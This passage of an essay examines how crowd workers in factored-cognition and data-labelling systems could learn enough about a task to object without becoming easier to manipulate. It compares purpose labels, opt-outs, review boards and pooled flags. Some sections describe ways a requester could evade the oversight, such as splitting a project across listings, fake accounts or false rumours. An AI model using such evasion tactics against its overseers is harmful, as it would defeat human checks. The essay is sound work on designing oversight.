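| Honest design error | Two sensible questions lead to bookings that nobody can pause | Hurts, because the error is in how the pieces fit together | It can alert designers who would want to know |

More context can sometimes also protect people from corrupting input. In the sabotage experiment by Lasecki and colleagues, most workers typed the wrong word when the handwriting was unclear, but far fewer did when they could see that the instruction was wrong. The experiment doesn't refute Christiano, who was worried about much subtler arguments, but it suggests that limiting what people see can leave them open to simple lies even if it protects them from complicated ones.

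In most of the documented crowd-work cases, such as that of the Moscow surveillance suppliers, the harmful purpose was the requester's own. Giving workers even less context would not have protected anyone in those cases. Limiting context makes more sense when a trustworthy team faces capable outside manipulators, though the team would still need some other protection from its own design errors.

### How many wrong refusals is a right one worth?

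As an invented example, suppose that one task in 1,000 is harmful. Workers recognise and refuse 30% of the harmful tasks, but also wrongly refuse 2% of the harmless ones.

In 100,000 tasks, 100 are harmful and workers stop 30 of them. They also refuse 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless tasks. Dividing 1,998 by 30 gives about 67, so allowing refusals pays only if averting one harm is worth more than about 67 lost tasks. In general, with h as the share of tasks that are harmful, d as the share of those that workers catch, and f as the share of harmless tasks they wrongly refuse:

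harmless tasks lost per harm averted = f(1 − h) / dh

Only about 1.5% of the refusals in this example are correct. A manager who investigated each one would soon conclude that workers who refuse are nearly always wrong, even if the few correct refusals did far more good than the rest did harm.

Workers may catch fewer than 30% of harmful tasks. In the graph experiment, about 13% of the workers who would have done an honest job refused an openly dishonest one. If workers caught only 13%, about 154 harmless tasks would be lost for each harm averted.

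Some requesters already give each task to three workers. They could drop a task only when at least two of the three refuse it. If the workers decide independently, this prevents most of the wrong refusals, but it also overrules some workers who are right. The table includes the effect of a false rumour that makes 20% of workers refuse harmless tasks:

| For every 100,000 tasks | Harmful tasks stopped | Harmless tasks lost | Lost per harm averted |
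|---|---|---|---|
| One worker decides | 30 | 1,998 | 67 |
| Two of three must refuse | 22 | 118 | 5.5 |
| One worker decides, with the rumour | 30 | 19,980 | 666 |
| Two of three must refuse, with the rumour | 22 | 10,390 | 481 |

Voting reduces the losses from refusal about twelvefold when workers' mistakes are scattered at random, the case reliability amplification addresses. It helps much less when the same false story has misled many workers. An adversary could therefore make refusal look like a bad policy by spreading enough false alarms.

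The sum is also correct only if refusing a harmful task prevents a whole harm. That might be true of someone who refuses to launch a missile. At one cent a task, losing 67 harmless tasks for each correct refusal would cost only 67 cents, and preventing almost any harm is worth more than that. But in the search for one protester, only one set of faces in 14.4 million contains the person the police want, so each correct refusal has a 1 in 14.4 million chance of preventing the arrest. If each one costs 67 cents in lost harmless tasks, preventing the arrest would have to be worth about $9.6 million (67 cents × 14.4 million) for refusals to be worthwhile. Dividing the search into smaller pieces makes each refusal look less worthwhile, even though the arrest is just as harmful.

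Refusals also harm and benefit different people. Requesters with harmless projects lose the 1,998 tasks, while those who benefit are mostly people such as the protester, who have no say in how the platform works. A requester who counts only its own losses will want workers who never refuse, even when refusals do more good than harm overall.

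## How could workers see enough to object without becoming easier to manipulate?

A requester that counts only its own losses has no reason to make refusing easy, so any arrangement that helps workers object has to involve someone else. The arrangement should also give outsiders as few new ways to corrupt the workers as possible. The table compares five possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the worker learns | Who vouches for it | How someone could abuse it | Evidence |
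|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose before recruitment | The client and the intended use | The client, unless someone checks | Lying, or vague wording | A false purpose has recruited people as well as a true one might |
| Opt-out by category | Nothing about any single task | Whoever sorts projects into categories | Mislabelling, or keeping a list of likely objectors | None yet |
| More context on request | As much as the client will answer | The client | Talking workers round | One small workplace |
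| Reviewers who see the whole task but do none of it | That somebody approved it | The reviewers | Pressure on reviewers, or hiding things from them | Ethics boards in research |
| Independent channel for concerns | Nothing new, unless someone replies | Whoever investigates | False reports, or tracing the person who complained | Mostly cases where the channel was missing |

Nobody seems to have tested any of the five in a factored-cognition system. The evidence comes from paid data work, research ethics and disputes inside technology companies.

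### Stating the purpose before people sign up

A low-bandwidth overseer can safely read about ten words, and a sentence about Iran's police uses seven of them. A standard label would use far less of that allowance. Suppose a platform attaches one of 16 labels to every task, such as "medical research", "policing" or "weapons". Choosing among 16 labels takes four bits, equivalent to about a word and a half of ordinary English. Saunders's lower limit of 10⁸ possible inputs is about 26.6 bits, so the label uses 15% of the allowance. The client also can't use the label to persuade the worker, because someone else wrote the list.

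A short label stating the task's purpose needn't break Christiano's rule about guessing the parent question, as long as enough equally common questions share that label. It therefore adds little room for manipulation, but it doesn't help if the operator can lie. Chandler and Kapelner recruited more people with an untrue story about cancer research than with no story, and Iran's police could choose the label "missing persons". Someone other than the operator has to compare the label with the contract, the client's other business and where the data ends up. That person would need a legal right to see the contract, since even Appen's managers couldn't always find out what their projects were for.

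An accurate label can still describe a project too narrowly for workers to judge it. Miceli reports that workers on the platform Clickworker helped produce voice samples for a German government system that analyses asylum seekers' dialects to judge where they come from. "Speech recognition" would be accurate, but a worker deciding whether to take part needs to know what decision will depend on her recording.

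Some workers object to the client, whatever their own task is for. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who worked on making the electricity grid use less energy. She was troubled by Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. An honest description of her own project would have given her nothing to object to. In the Pulitzer Center investigation, Joan Kinyua, who leads the Kenyan data workers' association, asks companies to tell workers both who they are working for and why.

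The closest thing to a written rule comes from Fairwork, a research project that rates how platforms treat workers. Under its certification standard for AI work, clients should explain the work's purpose and intended use before or when they engage workers, "where this is reasonably foreseeable". That condition leaves a large gap, because a company that sells labelled data from a catalogue can often say it didn't foresee the buyer. The standard also doesn't require anyone to check whether the client's explanation is true.

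Few companies have faced this kind of assessment. According to Silva in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Fairwork had assessed only four of the roughly 30 suppliers SOMO counted, and all four scored below five out of ten, though the scores covered pay and conditions generally rather than disclosure. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used. Amazon vets the labelling firms in its cloud marketplace on matters such as cybersecurity and whether staff sign non-disclosure agreements, and it could ask about purposes at the same time.

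Data protection law gives some workers a stronger claim to know a task's purpose. James Oyange, of the African Content Moderators Union, points out that European law limits companies to using personal data for the purpose they collected it for, and argues that AI firms violate such laws when they gather workers' photographs, voices and biometrics. But these rules protect the person the data is about, so they entitle a worker who sells pictures of her own passport to an explanation, but not a worker who compares a protester's face with five others.

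### Opting out of a kind of work

Kauffman, who stopped marking footpaths for GeoHIVE, proposes a simpler remedy. Platforms already ask new workers about things like the devices they own and the music they like, and use the answers to decide which tasks to show them. Kauffman argues that if a platform can exclude someone from a task for not owning an iPhone, it should also let workers tick a box to exclude weapons and surveillance work.

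An opt-out suits a low-bandwidth system well. The worker decides once, before she sees any task, and reads nothing extra afterwards. She also doesn't have to tell a police search from a family's when the two look the same, because the platform doesn't send her police searches.

The platform then has to know which version is which, so opt-outs need the same independent checking as a statement of purpose. The platform also needs a rule for work with several uses. If it had excluded Fatma from any project with a listed surveillance use, she could have avoided the satellite images, whose buyer advertised surveillance drones, but she would also have lost tasks that only ever helped aircraft to land. For someone like Kauffman, who was ill and had no other way to earn, a broad opt-out could be expensive. Under Fairwork's standard, at least, turning down tasks mustn't count against a worker's rating.

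Opting out lets workers avoid tasks that violate their conscience, but it may not help those who want to protest a project. A list of everyone who has opted out also identifies likely objectors, which would be useful to a requester with something to hide. Even if the list stays private, opt-outs keep the people most likely to notice and complain off a harmful project. If the workers who refused to draw the dishonest COVID-19 graph had opted out of misinformation beforehand, the requester would have hired from the rest and met less resistance.

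No evidence yet shows how many crowd workers would tick such a box, but people with more bargaining power are asking for something similar. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind staff who were trying to unionise wanted an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a union vote was approaching by 1 December at the London office, where the union would represent 1,200 people. The organisers want to be able to withdraw their work from technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately. These engineers can often find out what a project is for, and a collective agreement would give them terms they could enforce.

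### Asking the client

*When Workers Want to Say No* (DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of workers asking for more context. The workers were at DataWorks, a data company that researchers run inside an American university. It trains and employs people from groups with little access to computing jobs. A researcher at another institution hired DataWorks to label short statements as examples of African American Vernacular English or not. Some statements came from social media, and others from an algorithm that the client already knew was flawed and hoped to improve.

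The workers, who were all Black Americans, soon found offensive material in the data, and then began to doubt the project itself. One asked, "Who really wants to be able to identify Black speakers?" and wondered what would happen to the speakers afterwards. The workers asked to meet the client, and DataWorks stopped the labelling until they got an answer.

At the first meeting, a graduate student explained that the study would show how poor existing algorithms were, which didn't reassure anyone. He came back some weeks later with a profanity filter, a space for comments, and a third answer, "concerning", in addition to "correct" and "incorrect". The workers finished the first batch. Months later a second batch arrived, still containing offensive statements. By then DataWorks had hired new people, who hadn't heard how the research might help anyone and saw only the harm it might do.

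This time the lead investigator came, answered questions and agreed to stricter filtering. She also offered to sign an agreement, written by the workers, on how the client could use the data. They completed the project after she signed it.

More context seems to have helped the workers object to real faults, and it may have kept them from abandoning useful research over a suspicion they couldn't check. They could tell from the next batch that the client hadn't kept its promise about offensive material, but they had no similar way to check its promise about future use. DiSalvo and colleagues admit that such agreements are nearly impossible to enforce unless a law or policy backs them.

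The meetings also had the weakness that worried Christiano. The lead investigator changed the workers' minds in a conversation with no limit on what she could say, and nobody independent confirmed her account. There is no sign that she misled them, but a dishonest client would have wanted the same kind of meeting. A more restricted version might let workers choose from a fixed list of questions, such as "Could someone be arrested because of my answer?", and have an independent person answer yes or no. Each answer would give the worker at most one bit of information, which would leave little room for persuasion, but workers couldn't ask anything that the list's writers hadn't thought of.

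DataWorks is close to a best case. It had hired only 13 people in all. They had salaries and health insurance, had spent about three and a half months in weekly workshops on how data can cause harm, and stayed on full pay during the stoppage. A crowd worker who earns a few cents per task would not be paid for the time she spent asking questions.

### Reviewers who see the whole task

Participants in deceptive research can't know exactly what they are part of, so other people have long checked the studies for them. In the United States, federal rules require the ethics boards for the research they cover to have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, and members can't take part in reviewing a study if they have a conflicting interest. American psychologists' professional rules allow deception only if the likely value of a study justifies it and no honest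 method would work. They forbid misleading people about severe distress or physical pain. Afterwards, researchers must explain the deception to participants and let them withdraw their data.

The federal rules also offer a lighter procedure for some low-risk studies if participants agree in advance to be misled about the purpose. Data workers could similarly agree not to know what a task is for, on the condition that a board knows and that they will find out later.

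Such boards can prevent harm, as when one kept the falsified graphs from Cohn's experiment off social media. Debriefing is harder to apply to work done for clients. A psychologist can delete one person's answers, but once a client has trained software on a worker's labels, withdrawing them may not change the software. The client would need to tell her the purpose while it could still remove her work.

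A reviewer who reads everything is as exposed to clever arguments as any high-bandwidth overseer. Allowing reviewers to send workers only an approval and one of the 16 labels can contain the damage. A corrupted reviewer could then approve a bad project but couldn't pass the corrupting argument on to workers. Workers would still have to rely on the reviewers' honesty, much as they now rely on the requester's.

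Nobody could read the whole tree in a large factored-cognition system, but a reviewer looking for the purpose could start at the top. In Ought's thought experiment each person delegates to 100 others, so the top two levels contain 101 workspaces. At Mosaic's limit of 400 characters each, they would hold about 7,000 words, which would take perhaps half an hour to read. The two innocent questions about the clinic might well be in those workspaces. A requester could defeat this review by never entering the real question. If the police submit "Is this person in the database?" as the top question, the tree contains no mention of an arrest, so reviewers also have to investigate the client.

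The rule for combining reviewers' judgments also matters. Suppose five reviewers each recognise half of harmful projects and wrongly reject 2% of harmless ones. If they judge independently and any one of them can veto a project, they stop 97% of the harmful projects and about 10% of the harmless ones. A veto also makes each reviewer's refusal decisive, which leaves less room for the "someone else will do it anyway" reasoning seen in the mouse experiment.

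Keeping reviewers independent is difficult, because a company that appoints them can also ignore or mislead them, as Dragonfly's managers did with Google's privacy staff. The DeepMind employees have asked for an independent ethics body as well as the right to refuse.

### Somewhere to take a concern

A worker who notices something wrong needs a way to report it to someone who doesn't answer to the operator. The Manhattan Project's petitioners had only the official channel, and their petitions ended up in a secret file.

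Companies that hire data workers mostly offer their own support channels. Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that Scale AI, a large American data supplier, told the news agency AFP that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them stop a task at any time, and provides an anonymous support hotline. These measures are meant for workers upset by the material, and would be of little use to someone who is given a bland satellite image but feels uneasy about the client.

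Complaining can also be risky. Rojas reports that GlobalLogic, a subcontractor on Google's Gemini models, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several complained about pay and working conditions. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, but other workers would reasonably notice it. Under one of Appen's terms, which Dias quotes, workers must not discuss confidential information in groups or chats outside the company's own channels, which makes it hard for them even to ask one another whether something seems wrong.

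Codes of conduct have so far concentrated on pay and conditions. Kinyua (2025), in *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up*, presented the experience of Kenyan data workers, whose association has helped develop the country's first model contract and voluntary code of conduct for AI data work. According to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, the association was drafting the code with two government ministries, a human rights organisation and others. Rojas lists fair pay, breaks, free association and psychological support among the code's aims. That list doesn't include a right to know the client, which Kinyua has asked for elsewhere.

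In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a treaty on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for the gig economy. It covers self-employed workers as well as employees (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193*, 2026). The treaty, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or affect their access to work, but it does not entitle workers to know who the client is or what the work is for.

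The convention does include a right to stop work, but only for a worker who reasonably believes that she faces imminent and serious danger to her own life or health, so danger to a protester doesn't count. Governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a platform could cite that clause to keep clients' names secret. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the second country ratifies. It passed 406 to 8, with the United States voting against it, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

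Laws that protect whistleblowers help with some concerns. The EU's 2019 directive covers self-employed people and subcontractors' staff, and it protects someone who reports a reasonable suspicion that turns out to be mistaken. But it applies to breaches of EU law in certain areas, so it probably wouldn't protect a worker who reported a lawful surveillance project because she thought it was wrong. Fairwork's standard has a similar gap. It prohibits non-disclosure agreements that prevent workers from reporting health and safety concerns, but it doesn't mention concerns about what the work is for.

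When people have no trusted channel for raising concerns, they go public. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), an interview with Kinyua, describes data workers' "name and shame" campaigns. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff. Publicity can work, but it puts a heavy burden on one person, and a false story about an honest project can reach the public the same way. An independent investigator could check the story first.

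### Adding up weak suspicions

Most workers who see a piece of a harmful project will have only a faint suspicion, if any, but many faint suspicions together can still give a reliable warning. Suppose every task has a button marked "concerning", like the answer DataWorks' client added, and a worker who presses it can carry on working. If, to use invented numbers, 1% of workers flag a harmful task and 0.5% flag a harmless one, a single flag only doubles the odds that the task is harmful.

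A "task" here means a whole batch of similar pieces from one project. With 1,000 workers, a harmful task gets about ten flags and a harmless one about five. Chance often moves those totals by two or three, so they overlap a good deal. With 10,000 workers, the averages are 100 and 50, and chance usually moves the totals by no more than about ten. The last column below assumes, as before, that one task in 1,000 is harmful.

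| Workers | Alarm sounds at | Harmful tasks caught | Harmless tasks that set it off | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 flags | 67% | 7% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 75 flags | over 99% | under 0.1% | 64% |

An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 shouldn't stop a project, but the reviewers could use it to choose which tasks to examine. In the first row, they would find two thirds of the harmful tasks by examining about one task in 15.

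The button also records objections from workers who don't refuse. In the graph experiment, a much larger share of people called the dishonest job unacceptable than refused it. Some of those who went ahead might have pressed a button that carried no penalty and didn't require them to confront anyone.

Flags do little to make workers easier to manipulate, because pressing a button doesn't require them to read anything more. They also avoid Wentworth's problem of compelling but false messages, because only a number reaches the top, and it can't contain an argument.

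The calculation depends on workers judging independently. Suppose a false rumour reaches the workers on one in every 50 harmless tasks and leads 3% of them to flag the task. With 10,000 workers, each of those tasks would collect about 300 flags, far above the threshold. False alarms would outnumber real ones by about 20 to one, and adding more workers wouldn't help. An opponent could also set off the alarm with fake accounts, without fooling any workers. A harmless task already gets about 50 flags, so 25 fake accounts would be enough about half the time. With 1,000 workers, four would be enough more often than not.

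Someone other than the requester also has to collect the flags. If each worker can report only to the requester, the 100 people who flagged a harmful task won't learn about one another, and the requester can ignore them all. Workers can pool reports independently, as Mechanical Turk workers have done since 2009 by sharing information about requesters on Turkopticon, a website outside Amazon's control. But a requester could post the same project under ten names, with 1,000 workers on each. Each listing would then get about ten flags, far below 75. Whoever ran the alarm would have to know that all ten listings came from the same requester, without revealing to that requester which workers had flagged them.

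Pooling can't create evidence that the pieces don't contain. If harmful and harmless tasks look identical, workers will flag both at the same rate, and the alarm will be useless however many people take part. Losing only part of the evidence can make it nearly useless too. Suppose a requester crops the crowd out of nine photographs in ten, so that only one worker in ten gets a piece with any clue in it and the rest flag at the ordinary 0.5%. A harmful task then averages 55 flags among 10,000 workers instead of 100, and the alarm catches fewer than one in 100 such tasks. Restoring its original accuracy would take roughly 700,000 workers and a new threshold.
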